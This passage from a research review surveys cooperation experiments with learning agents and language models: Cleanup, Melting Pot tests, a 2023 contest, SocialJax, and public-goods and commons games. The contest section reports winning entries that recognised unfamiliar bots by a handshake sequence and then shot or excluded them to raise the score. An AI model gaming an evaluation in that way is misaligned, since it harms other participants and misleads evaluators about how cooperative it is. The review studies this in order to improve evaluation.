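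The 2025 paper is also more cautious about why people cooperate. It does not claim that concern for reputation must be the mechanism, and it invites other researchers to find models that fit the same facts. The two facts it lists are that people cooperate when they can identify one another and track contributions, and that anonymity "destroys" cooperation. "Destroys" is too strong, because anonymous groups still did 85 per cent as much cleaning as identifiable ones.

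Hughes, Zhu and colleagues believe that none of the earlier models of cooperation in Cleanup predicts an effect of anonymity, because those agents respond to rewards or behaviour, not identity. This is plausible for inequity aversion, but less so for the imitators that Eccles and colleagues trained in 2019. An imitator needs to see what its partner does, even if it doesn't need to know who the partner is. The anonymous condition hid the bars showing other players' contributions as well as their identities, and losing the bars might well affect an imitator. Nobody has yet run these models under both conditions.

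The paper also proposes an explanation for turn-taking. When a cleaner returns to the orchard, the others can see that waste will soon build up, so they can learn when to go to the river. Agents that explore at random are very unlikely to stay in five separate areas long enough to discover that territories work. People may miss territories because video games have taught them to explore the whole map. Turn-taking is then a focal point, a solution that players settle on because it stands out, in this case as the easiest to learn. The agents' behaviour is weak support for this idea, however, if the penalty for not cleaning recently already favours short visits. The beam may also matter, because agents in the commons game learned to hold territory when they could remove intruders, whereas a fine in Cleanup leaves an intruder in place.

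The two papers describe the agents' anonymous condition differently. The 2021 version limits how far agents can see others' contributions, while the 2025 version adds substantial noise to that information. Since the reported results are identical, at least one description must be incomplete or wrong, and anyone repeating the simulation would need to know which.

### Why pair people with learning agents?

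Hertz and colleagues argue that simulations and laboratory experiments can improve each other. People and artificial agents can act in the same simulated world with the same basic moves, so researchers can train agents first, see which patterns emerge, and then check whether people show the same patterns. If people behave differently, the researchers can change the agents' rewards, attention or memory and try again. They can also alter the simulated world, for instance by making waste build up faster, to see how an intervention might affect a group before trying it on people.

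In the matrix version of Cleanup, players choose between "clean" and "eat". Hertz and colleagues note that players on the grid could cooperate by taking turns, which requires trust, or by each looking after a patch of river and orchard, which requires boundaries. A two-move model cannot represent this difference. It could have predicted that people would contribute more when others could identify them, as experiments with simple contribution games had already found. The grid was needed to study where and when people clean, but the human evidence is weakest on those questions.

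A model's match with human data is also less impressive if researchers had seen the data when they built the model. The 2021 paper presents the agents' turn-taking as a prediction that the human groups then confirmed, while the 2025 paper presents the human findings before the model. Agents with a different penalty might also have matched the direction of all four human differences, so a stronger test would fix the model in advance and use it to predict the results of a new experiment.

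### What the experiments leave open

The same people played both versions of Cleanup, so differences in gaming skill cannot easily explain why groups did better on average when players were identifiable. Skill could still explain why some groups did better than others. It also affects what counts as a contribution, because someone who aims badly may spend many steps cleaning and remove little waste.

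It is less certain why identifiability helped. Participants reported more concern about what others thought of their cleaning in the identifiable condition, averaging 4.0 on a seven-point scale against 1.8 in the anonymous one. That supports the reputation explanation, but the identifiable condition also gave everyone more information about the state of the work, which could have helped them coordinate even if they didn't care about their reputation. A version with five unlabelled bars and identical players would help separate the two explanations. Players in the identifiable condition could also single out a known free-rider for a fine, and the researchers did not vary the fines, so some of the extra cleaning may have come from fear of losing 40 points.

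All of these participants came from university pools, played in pairs or groups of five, and stayed for a single session of an hour or two. They had little time to develop lasting rules and never had to live with the consequences of a ruined river. Neither McKee and colleagues nor Friedman and Oprea gave people the same dilemma both as a payoff table and as a space to move around in. An experiment that did both would need to match the incentives, the information and the speed of response, and vary only whether players had to carry out cooperation as a series of moves.

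## Melting Pot and cooperation with unfamiliar partners

The students in Friedman and Oprea's experiment usually managed to cooperate with a new partner every minute, but most of the learning agents in earlier experiments played only with their training partners. Familiarity makes no difference in the two-move model, because all cooperators are equally good partners. But a learned policy may depend on the habits of particular partners, as Lanctot and colleagues found in laser tag.

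Suppose that seven agents train together in Clean Up, the river-cleaning game, and that two of them learn always to clean while the other five learn always to eat. The group earns a lot. A tester then fills the seven places by drawing from these policies at random, with repeats allowed. There is a 9 per cent chance that the new group has no cleaner and earns nothing. If the tester instead fills all seven places with copies of one randomly chosen policy, the chance is 71 per cent. The five agents that always eat could not have earned their high return in training without the two that clean.

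### How a Melting Pot test works

Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, built a set of tests for this problem. They give the example of a company that makes self-driving cars. It does not know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic, so the cars have to cope with human drivers, with rivals' cars and with one another. A test has five steps:

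1. Choose a game, which Melting Pot calls a substrate. It consists of the map, the objects and the rules.
2. Let researchers train agents in this game by any method and for as long as they like. These agents are the focal population, the one under test.
3. Separately train a background population of bots, which the focal agents never meet in training.
4. Put some focal agents and some bots into the game together. This combination is a scenario. The focal agents' policies stay fixed, so they can adapt to the bots only by using what they see and remember during the episode.
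5. Average the returns of the focal agents over many episodes, leaving out the bots.

With m focal agents, the score for a scenario is the expected value of

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{focal}} R_i$$

where R_i is the total reward of agent i. In some scenarios the focal agents are the majority ("residents"), and in others they are the minority ("visitors"). A third type has no bots and fills every place with copies of one focal policy, to see what would happen if everyone behaved that way.

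The designers make a bot by rewarding it for particular events, such as cleaning, and then combining the resulting behaviours with simple rules. One bot in Clean Up, for example, cleans only while others are cleaning. New bots take much less work than new games, so the suite could grow quickly. It went from about 85 scenarios in 21 games in 2021 to more than 250 in over 50 games in *Melting Pot 2.0* a year later.

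Returns vary widely between games, so Melting Pot rescales them. The worst agent, usually one that moves at random, gets 0, and the best, usually an "exploiter" trained on the test scenario itself, gets 1. The rescaled scores can be misleading in Coins, the suite's version of the Coin Game, because random players lose many points there. If a random player scored −100 and the exploiter 20, an agent that earned 0 by grabbing every coin would get a rescaled score of 0.83. All the algorithms in *Melting Pot 2.0* looked strong in Coins for this reason, although none had learned to cooperate.

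### A partner that retaliates

In one Coins scenario, the bot collects only coins of its own colour until the focal agent takes three coins of that colour within 150 steps. It then takes coins of both colours for the next 150 steps. In another scenario, the bot never retaliates. As in the original game, a player gains 1 point for collecting any coin, and the owner of a stolen coin loses 2.

Suppose 15 coins of each colour appear every 150 steps, and two players who want the same coin are equally likely to get it. The table shows average points per 150 steps, first for the focal agent and then for the bot.

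| Focal agent's policy | Bot that retaliates | Bot that never retaliates |
|---|---|---|
| Take only own colour | 15 and 15 | 15 and 15 |
| Also take two of the bot's coins | 17 and 9 | 17 and 9 |
| Take every coin it can | 6.4 and −2.1 | 22.5 and −7.5 |

An agent that takes every coin has earned 9 by the time it steals its third, after about 60 steps. It then earns nothing on average for 150 steps. The figure of 6.4 assumes that the bot resets its count after each punishment, and the agent would earn less if it did not.

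The developers describe cooperation as the best policy against the retaliating bot, but their rule leaves a small loophole. An agent that steals only two coins in any 150 steps goes unpunished and gains a little, as long as it loses less to detours than it gains by stealing. Thresholds in reciprocal rules such as amTFT have the same weakness. Against the bot that never retaliates, the developers describe defection as the best policy. An agent that takes everything gets the highest score, even though the two players together earn 15 instead of 30.

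In one Clean Up scenario, four focal agents share the map with three free riders, bots that eat apples and never clean. The developers suggest that all four agents should clean at once, so that apples grow faster than the bots can eat them and some are left when the cleaners return. An agent that has learned to stop cleaning whenever someone else free-rides would do badly here, although the same caution might protect it in Coins.

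### Early results with group reward

In 2021, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues trained agents with three learning algorithms, for a billion steps in each game. They also trained versions that learned from the group's average reward instead of their own. On average, these group-minded agents scored lower than the selfish ones, even though this was a test of cooperation.

According to Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, agents rewarded as a group had trained only with others who shared their goal. They learned to cooperate but not to protect themselves, so bots that defected could exploit them. In a Stag Hunt game, two of the three algorithms did about as well in training with group reward as with individual reward, but the group-reward versions came closer to random play in the tests. Clean Up was an exception, since only the agents trained on group reward did significantly better than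 random there.

The 2022 experiments reproduced both the overall result and the exception. But group reward now worked best in the Stag Hunt games, so the earlier evidence of exploitation there was not robust. The simplest of the three algorithms rose from last place to first, probably because the developers had added a component that rescales rewards during learning. The 2021 results came from one training run per algorithm and game, and the 2022 results came from three. The developers offer the 2022 figures only as a rough guide to what standard methods could do without careful tuning.

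The comparison also depends on whose returns are counted. In the 2021 results, the bots usually earned more alongside agents trained on group reward than alongside selfish ones, so agents with lower scores could be better partners.

Some researchers use Melting Pot's games without its tests. *CoDreamer* (2024), which studies communication between agents, evaluates them only in the original games and rewards each agent with the sum of all agents' rewards. This is a reasonable way to study teamwork, but the shared reward removes the social dilemma, and the agents never play with unfamiliar partners.

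### A cooperation contest won by a set of rules

In a 2023 public contest, teams trained agents for four Melting Pot games: Clean Up, Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix, a berry-planting game and Territory: Rooms, in which players earn reward by claiming walls. The organisers wanted agents that achieve their own goals in ways that also promote the group's welfare. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Contest* page, they ranked entries only by the focal agents' average return because they expected agents would have to cooperate to score well.

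*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition with more than 600 participants. Teams could practise on 22 public scenarios. In the final test, 23 teams faced 51 scenarios whose bots they had not been able to inspect, and eight of them beat the best earlier algorithm.

The winning entry consisted of hand-written rules for each game, many of which told focal agents from bots. In Territory: Rooms, each agent began by turning and firing its claiming beam in a fixed sequence, and identified any neighbour that did not do the same as a bot. The agents then tried to remove the bots for the rest of the episode by shooting them, and took over their walls. In Clean Up, the agents first lined up along the west wall, and at step 35 the two nearest the water became cleaners. In the Prisoner's Dilemma game, they preferred red resources, which stood for defection in the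 2021 rules.

Another of the top six teams trained neural networks, hoping that its agents would also cooperate with each other but cooperate only weakly with the bots, or defect against them. In the berry game, the agents were supposed to identify themselves by turning blue, an unpopular colour, but the team had mixed up the codes for red and blue and noticed only on the last day.

This trick does not require a map. In a repeated two-move game, a program could open with a fixed sequence of cooperation and defection and treat any partner that did not match it as an outsider. The weakness was in the scoring rule, which rewarded agents for helping each other and ignored what happened to everyone else.

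Trivedi and colleagues found that high-scoring teams often left the bots with low returns, especially when the teams used hand-written rules. In one recorded episode, two focal agents shot the only bot and then divided the territory peacefully between themselves. The organisers had assumed that learning agents would not exploit the difference between focal agents and bots, and they had not allowed for hand-written agents. They now recommend several measures of welfare. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues had already proposed two in 2021: the bots' average return and the equality of their returns, measured as in the commons game.

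The top two teams also owed their places to very high scores in a few games and did badly in others, so the organisers suggest ranking entries separately by game. A good hand-written rule could help strangers as much as a good neural network, but rules written for four particular games are weak evidence of how an agent would do in a fifth. The same organisers planned a successor contest for language-model agents, which *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) describes.

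### Estimating abilities from scores

Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, used the contest results to study which cooperative abilities the entries had. They started with 16 labels that the organisers had attached to the 51 scenarios, such as whether a scenario called for reciprocity. They dropped labels that duplicated others or were not associated with lower scores, since a real demand should make a scenario harder. Seven remained: reciprocity, forgiveness, teaching, following conventions, coping with time pressure, acting as a visitor and dealing with prosocial newcomers.

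For each entry, they then fitted a statistical model with one ability θ for each demand and a base chance ρ for demands that are absent. Both lie between 0 and 1. The expected score in a scenario, rescaled to the same range, is the product of seven factors:

$$\text{expected score} = \prod_{j=1}^{7}\lambda_j, \qquad \lambda_j = \begin{cases}\theta_j & \text{if demand } j \text{ is present}\\ \rho & \text{if it is absent}\end{cases}$$

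Suppose an entry has a base chance of 0.95 and abilities of 0.6 for reciprocity and 0.8 for acting as a visitor. In a scenario that demands only these two abilities, its expected score is 0.95⁵ × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 0.37. In a scenario that demands none of the seven abilities, it is 0.95⁷, or about 0.70. Because the model multiplies the factors, strength in one ability cannot fully make up for weakness in another.

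The estimation works backwards from such sums. Every value of an ability starts out equally likely, and the model then gives more weight to values that fit the entry's actual scores, averaged over blocks of five episodes. If an entry's scores drop sharply whenever reciprocity is required, its estimated reciprocity will be low. Tešić and colleagues compared profiles only for entries where the model explained more than a quarter of the variation in scores not used for fitting.

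High-scoring entries did not reliably have stronger prosocial abilities. Higher-ranked entries were stronger in some abilities, but some lower-ranked ones were better at reciprocity, following conventions and dealing with prosocial newcomers. The entries hardly differed in teaching, forgiveness or coping with time pressure, possibly because few scenarios tested these. The clearest pattern was the top entries' considerably higher base chance. They did especially well in scenarios with none of the seven demands. Tešić and colleagues consider it plausible that the top entries, including some that used learning, gained much of their advantage in scenarios where cooperation brought no extra benefit.

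This is useful evidence against reading the ranking as an order of cooperativeness, but the profiles measure abilities less directly than their names suggest. The model estimates "reciprocity" from focal agents' returns in scenarios that people labelled as requiring it, not from the agents' behaviour. An entry that did well in such a scenario by shooting the reciprocating bot would get credit for reciprocity without having reciprocated.

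Tešić and colleagues acknowledge that the model also leaves out which game each scenario belongs to. If many reciprocity scenarios come from the Prisoner's Dilemma, an entry that navigates badly in that game may appear to lack reciprocity. The overall winner was among the weakest entries in that game. The accuracy check is also fairly easy, because the blocks held back for testing apparently came from scenarios that had supplied blocks for fitting. Predicting scores in new scenarios would be harder.

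### When doing nothing scores best

An agent can also score well by ignoring its partners. In one scenario from a Melting Pot game where players cook soup together, an agent that moved at random outscored all the trained ones. It mostly stayed out of the way of a competent bot, while the trained agents interfered. Its score came from the bot's skill but, seen alone, could be mistaken for evidence of teamwork.

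Adding the bots' returns would expose some of these cases, such as the shot bot in Territory: Rooms, but not the random cook, since everyone benefits when it keeps out of the way. The combined total also can't be used across the whole suite, because it is always zero in purely competitive games, where one player's gain is another's loss. The four contest games were not purely competitive, so the organisers could have included the bots' returns in the ranking.

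### Counting what agents do

*SocialJax* reports a behavioural count alongside returns for each of its nine games, most of which come from Melting Pot. It counts the coins of their own colour that agents collect in Coins, the river squares they clean in Clean Up, and the apples left on the map in the Harvest games. In Coop Mining, agents can mine iron alone but need partners to mine gold, which is worth more, so *SocialJax* measures the amount of gold mined.

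These counts can also be misleading. In Harvest: Open, a version of the commons game, agents trained almost entirely to benefit others left an average of 38 apples but collected a return of only 255. Agents that shared all rewards equally left 24 apples and collected a return of 420. The first group looks more cooperative by the count, but nobody ate the apples it left. Agents that never eat would also get an excellent Harvest count.

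The amount of work agents do can be misleading in a similar way. In Clean Up, agents that gave another's reward half the weight of their own cleaned 107 squares, and agents that weighted all rewards equally cleaned 110, but the first group earned nearly twice as much. The number of squares cleaned doesn't show whether agents cleaned at the right time or returned to the apples afterwards.

The next table gives average returns for a standard learning algorithm in five of the games. The columns show how much an agent gains from another agent's reward, as a share of what it gains from its own.

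| Game | 0 (selfish) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 (all shared) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 39 | 93 | 162 | 163 | 164 |
| Harvest: Open | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| Clean Up | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |
| Coop Mining | 446 | 727 | 741 | 729 | 726 |
| Gift Refinement | 105 | 184 | 299 | 342 | 505 |

Selfish agents did worst in all five games. Gift Refinement, where tokens gain value when agents give them away, required complete reward sharing for the best result, while Coop Mining required very little. In Clean Up, complete sharing did worse than partial sharing. *SocialJax* attributes this to free-riding and to credit assignment, since it is hard to separate the effect of an agent's own cleaning when it receives everyone's rewards. Results at sharing levels of 0.5 and 0.75 varied so much between runs that the exact best level is uncertain.

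In the *SocialJax* Schelling diagram for Coins, an agent whose partner cooperates does better by cooperating than by defecting. This is the pattern of a Stag Hunt, whereas Lerer and Peysakhovich's policies had produced a Prisoner's Dilemma. One possible explanation is that the selfish policies in *SocialJax* were poor at collecting coins.

### What faster simulation permits

The main practical advance in *SocialJax* is faster training. On a machine with 14 processor cores and one graphics processor, a billion steps of training in Coins took less than 3 hours, compared with about 150 or 1,300 hours for Melting Pot, depending on the training software. In Clean Up, training was roughly 50 to 140 times faster. The speedup comes from running thousands of copies of a game in parallel on the graphics processor, since a single copy of Coins runs more slowly than the Melting Pot version.

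At that speed, a researcher could train agents at five levels of reward sharing, with ten random seeds each, in the 150 hours that one run used to take. Many of the studies since 2017 used very few training runs or did not report how many. Faster runs would address this weakness and make it easier to check whether a failure to cooperate disappears with longer training.

Faster training alone does not show how agents treat unfamiliar partners. The Schelling diagrams mix cooperators and defectors from separate training runs, but the main *SocialJax* results do not include the kind of test Melting Pot uses, with held-out partners. Researchers could use this speed to train a large, varied set of unfamiliar partners for each game, and record results for both the partners and the agents under test.

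## Language-model agents, from choosing a move to writing a policy

Even with the faster training in *SocialJax*, agents need a very large number of trial-and-error steps to learn Clean Up. A language model, the type of system behind chatbots, can play as soon as it has read the rules. It has already learned from a vast amount of text, which probably includes many discussions of free-riding and the Prisoner's Dilemma.

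Most agents in the earlier experiments learned their policies from reward, which gradually adjusted a neural network. A prompted language model usually keeps the same network throughout the game, and its moves depend on the text it reads. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* defines such an agent's policy as the model combined with its scaffolding, the surrounding code that stores memories and prepares observations. Rewording the prompt can therefore change the policy without changing the payoffs.

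A language model can also write a policy as a computer program, which then plays without calling the model again. Researchers can read the program, but it adapts to other players only in ways the model wrote into it.

### Back to the payoff table

Many researchers who study cooperation between language models have returned to games with a few fixed choices, which fit easily into a prompt. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) uses six such games, three about cooperation and three about punishment. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) uses 38 games, including four Prisoner's Dilemmas with different temptation payoffs. In the harshest of these, T is 7, R is 3 and S is 0. Two players who took turns exploiting each other would average 3.5 a round, more than the 3 from steady cooperation, so the game fails one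 of Leibo and colleagues' four conditions for a social dilemma.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied whether models that reason at length before answering cooperate more. Seven agents played 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, an agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to contribute to a common pool, which grew by 60 per cent before the agents divided it equally. If all seven agents are in one group, each contributed token returns 1.6/7, or about 0.23, to the contributor and increases the group's total by 0.6. Each round, agents also chose between a group whose members could pay to reward or punish one another and a group whose members could not.

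| Model | Average contribution (out of 20) | Free riders |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 5.4 | 69% |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 9.2 | 51% |
| o3-mini, low effort (reasoning) | 9.3 | 7% |
| o3-mini, medium effort (reasoning) | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort (reasoning) | 12.6 | 30% |

People in the original experiment contributed 18.3 on average. All the reasoning models contributed less than the four ordinary models that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tested. But o3-mini contributed more when it reasoned for longer, which counts against the idea that reasoning itself makes models selfish. The reasoning models also all came from OpenAI, so something else about how OpenAI trained them could explain their lower contributions.

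By design, the prompts gave the agents no goal. A model's contribution of 18 tokens might reflect a preference for a higher group payoff or an assumption about how a good participant should act.

### Cooperation with help from the rules

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removed that ambiguity by telling each model to maximise its own points. It tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The models played a Prisoner's Dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game and the Traveler's Dilemma, in which players gain by undercutting each other's prices.

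In single rounds, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time. Both versions of Gemini, which give the cleanest comparison, defected, so a model did not need explicit reasoning to act selfishly under this instruction. This result does not contradict the high contributions of ordinary models in 2025, because those models had no stated goal and played repeatedly.

Tewolde and colleagues then changed the rules in ways that, in theory, let selfish players cooperate. The table gives average payoffs, scaled so that 0 is what players get if all defect and 1 is what they get if all cooperate. The last column comes from a simulation in which models that earned more gradually replaced the others.

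| Change to the game | Equal mix of models | After replacement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated rounds with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| New partners, with their past moves shown | 0.32 | not tested |
| New partners, with their earlier partners' moves also shown | 0.23 | not tested |
| A mediator that can play on an agent's behalf | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts with payments that depend on moves | 0.80 | 1.00 |

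After each round, the game continued with a probability of 0.8. In this Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 2, 0, 3 and 1, the threat of permanent retaliation can sustain cooperation if that probability is at least 0.5. The models sustained cooperation fairly well with a fixed partner but poorly when partners changed. In the reputation games, they even cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record.

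Contracts and mediators did best partly because they require less of the players. Once agents have approved a contract, the experiment enforces the payments, so the agents don't have to trust each other's promises. Each combination of models played only three times, so the averages are more reliable than the result for any one combination.

### Paying to prevent a disaster that cannot happen

We also learn little from high contributions if a model would contribute the same amount whatever the stakes. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, using a game devised to study climate policy. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 units in each of ten rounds. If the group's contributions over all ten rounds total less than 120 units, a catastrophe destroys everyone's remaining units with probability p.

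If each player contributes an equal share of the target, 20 units, each keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each player can expect to keep 40(1 − p). The two amounts are equal when p is 1/2, so the group should contribute nothing below that risk and exactly 120 above it. At p = 0, contributing lowers a player's payoff and helps nobody else, because the pool returns nothing.

Huynh and colleagues tested five models from different companies, first in groups of identical copies. Four of the five contributed about 20 units at every positive risk level, and four contributed even when there was no risk. Human groups in the original experiment reached the target in half their games at 90 per cent risk and in none at 10 per cent.

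The original prompt did not state the player's goal. Huynh and colleagues then added that only the player's own final cash payoff mattered. With this change, most models stopped paying at zero risk, but only one of them adjusted fully to the size of the risk.

| Average contribution (out of 40) | No risk, original prompt | No risk, goal stated | 10% risk, goal stated | 90% risk, goal stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
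| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

A very cautious player might pay 20 units to remove a 10 per cent risk of losing everything, so the contributions at low risk are not clearly mistakes, but caution cannot explain the contributions at zero risk. In separate questions, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly identified which strategy had the higher average payoff and changed their answers as the risk changed. Their contributions in the game stayed almost the same, so misunderstanding the odds cannot fully explain them.

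Each model also played with five scripted partners. Together, the five models made the best possible response in only 186 of 1,000 games. In all 186, that response was to pay an equal share, which the models tended to do anyway. Some kept paying after the group had succeeded or could no longer succeed. The prompt did not show the running total, so addition errors may explain part of this waste.

A small difference in how much agents contributed could also make a group fail. Qwen usually contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the tenth, so groups of six Qwen agents collected about 108 units and missed the 120-unit target. They would have reached it if each agent had also contributed 2 units in the last round. Groups of six Gemini agents always reached the target, but when one Qwen agent replaced a Gemini agent, they succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. Five equal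 shares of 20 units plus Qwen's usual 18 make 118, which is 2 short of the target.

### Familiar games and small changes of wording

Tewolde and colleagues found that models did best in the Prisoner's Dilemma and suspect that the game is easy or appears especially often in training text. A model that recognises the game may reproduce a well-known answer without working through the payoffs. However, familiarity with a game's name explains little of the result in the catastrophe game. When Huynh and colleagues removed the name and the moral language, such as the claim that the group "must" reach the target, the four models that had paid at zero risk still paid.

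Other changes had large effects on particular models. The original prompt hinted twice at an equal split. Without these hints, Qwen's average contribution at positive risk rose from 18.4 to 34.7, while Gemini's stayed at 20, so the hints had apparently lowered Qwen's contributions.

*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports that multiplying every payoff by the same positive number changed how much models cooperated in 12,000 pairings across five languages. The effect depended on both the model and the language. Standard game theory predicts no effect, because this scaling leaves the incentives unchanged, as when an experimenter counts money in pence instead of pounds. A model's cooperation rate under one prompt is therefore weak evidence of how it would behave under another, even if the two games are mathematically identical.

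### The same average from different players

Suppose two players in one group of four always cooperate and the other two never do, while in another group all four players toss a coin each round to decide. Both groups cooperate half the time on average. Replacing the two defectors would greatly increase cooperation in the first group, but no player in the second group always defects.

This difference matters to researchers who want to use language models in place of people in simulations. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) compares models with people who had played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma on large networks. Each player chose one move for all its neighbours. From each neighbour, it earned 7 if both cooperated, 10 if it defected and the neighbour cooperated, and nothing otherwise. The prompts called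 the moves "green" and "brown" to make the game harder to recognise.

Nine models produced very different levels of cooperation. Llama 4 came closest to the human average, so Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues used it for the detailed comparison. As with people, its cooperation fell early and then levelled off. On a grid where each of 625 players had four neighbours, people cooperated 37 per cent of the time and Llama 4 agents 29 per cent. This rough match is less impressive than it seems, because the researchers had picked Llama 4 for its closeness to human behaviour.

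The individual players matched less well. On that grid, the standard deviation of individual cooperation rates was 17 percentage points for people and only 7 for the model's agents. People's willingness to cooperate depended on their own previous move and on what their neighbours had just done. The agents followed different rules, and after they had cooperated, their chance of cooperating again typically differed by about 40 percentage points from that of people in the same situation.

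Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues then replaced a fifth of the agents with players who chose at random. This reduced the error after cooperation to about 26 percentage points on the grid, but the agents' rules still differed from people's. A simulation like this might reproduce the overall trend and still be a poor guide to interventions that work by changing how individuals respond to their neighbours.

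### Fishing quotas, strikes and other conversations

Other researchers have added a changing resource and open discussion. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduced GovSim, in which language-model agents discuss and harvest a shared resource such as fish in a lake. According to *Theory of Scene* (2026), a game lasts up to 12 rounds and the pool holds at most 100 units. Whatever the agents leave doubles before the next round, but the resource collapses if it falls below 5 units.

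Five agents who take 10 units each from a full lake leave 50, which grow back to 100, so they can keep harvesting at this rate indefinitely. If each takes 12 instead, they leave 40, which grow to 80. After the next harvest they leave 20, which grow to 40, and in the third round they try to take 60 and empty the lake.

In 2024, even the best model sustained the resource to the end in fewer than 54 per cent of runs, and communication between the agents was important for success. These models are now more than two years old. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) attributes most of the failures to poor reasoning about the long-term effects of harvesting. If so, some agents that depleted the resource may have been willing to cooperate but not known how much restraint that required.

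One remedy, described in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), was a prompt that states the sustainable threshold and tells the agents what would happen if everyone exceeded it. *Theory of Scene* removes the discussions, and it also leaves out this prompt because the prompt supplies the reasoning that the agents are supposed to produce. Later versions of GovSim change the social structure instead. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* gives one agent the right to take everything that remains in the pool, and *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) arranges relationships between five agents in chains, stars and trees.

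The resource in GovSim changes over time, but an agent still chooses each harvest as a single number. An agent that decides to take 10 fish always carries out that decision, whereas an agent in the commons game has to find the right apples and leave the others alone.

The scenarios in the 2024 Concordia contest are more open-ended. Agents describe their intended actions in ordinary language, and a game master, also run by a language model, determines what happens. In one scenario, workers discuss whether to strike for higher wages, though each has an incentive to keep working. In others, merchants haggle over fruit, friends choose a pub, or villages negotiate an alliance against raiders.

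Twenty-five teams submitted scaffolding for the same model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and the organisers tested it in unfamiliar scenarios with both majority and minority roles, as in Melting Pot. The average score was 0.43, where 0 is the lowest possible score and 1 the highest. Only five entries clearly beat a simple baseline agent. Agents scored lower in scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Several teams reported much better results in the practice scenarios, which suggests that they had tailored their agents too closely to those scenarios. The contest used a small model from 2024 and 14 held-out scenarios, so its scores do not show what current models can do.

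Moves also still need labels when agents can talk freely. The organisers divided strategies into cooperative and non-cooperative ones in advance. Workers can make promises and threats in their own words, but each then either strikes or goes to work.

### One model, two versions of a dilemma

Researchers have also prompted language models to play on a grid. In *OpenSocialJax* (2026), five agents play Clean Up, and at every step the model reads a description of what its agent can see and returns one move. The agents cannot talk to each other. After each trial, the model condenses its notes into lessons and plans for the next one, so it can change its policy without changing its network. *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (2025) has both people and GPT-4 agents play Commons Harvest, with the GPT-4 agents' view of the map turned into text. *Training Small LLMs as Spatial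 Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) trains small language models to play Commons Harvest and Clean Up, so their policies come from both a language model and training on the games.

No published experiment appears to have given the same model one dilemma both as a two-move game and as a spatial or open-ended one, with the incentives held constant. One Concordia scenario includes the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and the Stag Hunt between rounds of conversation, but it was not a controlled comparison of the two formats. Comparing results across studies cannot replace such an experiment, because the models, stated goals and partners all differ. A proper test would derive the two-move game's payoffs from play in the spatial game and use the same instructions in both. If a model chose "clean" in the two-move game but the group still starved in the spatial one, researchers could look for the cause in navigation,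 timing or coordination.

### Programs that clean a river

Gallego, whose language models wrote programs that shared out the apples in Gathering, also had them write programs for a ten-agent version of Cleanup in which each use of the cleaning beam costs 1 point. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each worked through a loop with four steps:

1. The model reads a description of the game and writes a Python function that takes the full state of the map and an agent's number and returns that agent's next move.
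2. Software checks the function for forbidden operations and runs it for 50 steps. If it fails, the model gets the error message and tries again.
3. All ten agents run the same function in five test episodes.
4. The model receives its own code and the results, and writes an improved version.

The model revised its program three times. In one condition, the results included only the average reward per agent. In the other, they also included the measures of efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace that Perolat and colleagues had defined for the commons game. In both conditions, the model was told to maximise reward per agent.

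| Results in Cleanup | Efficiency, Claude | Equality, Claude | Efficiency, Gemini | Equality, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First program, no revision | −1.01 | −3.06 | 0.45 | −0.45 |
| Revised using reward only | 1.14 | −0.47 | 1.79 | 0.13 |
| Revised using reward and social measures | 1.37 | 0.09 | 2.75 | 0.54 |

Efficiency and equality can both fall below zero here, because agents lose points for cleaning and some end with a negative total. For example, if one of two agents ends with 10 points and the other with −6, equality is −1.

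The extra measures raised Gemini's efficiency by 54 per cent in Cleanup but made almost no difference in Gathering, where it scored 4.59 with them and 4.58 without. Gallego's explanation is that a low reward in Cleanup can mean either that too few agents are cleaning and the river stays dirty, or that too many are cleaning when they could be eating. The reward alone doesn't distinguish the two, but low sustainability points to too little cleaning and low equality to too much. With this information, the models wrote programs that sent more agents to the river as pollution increased.

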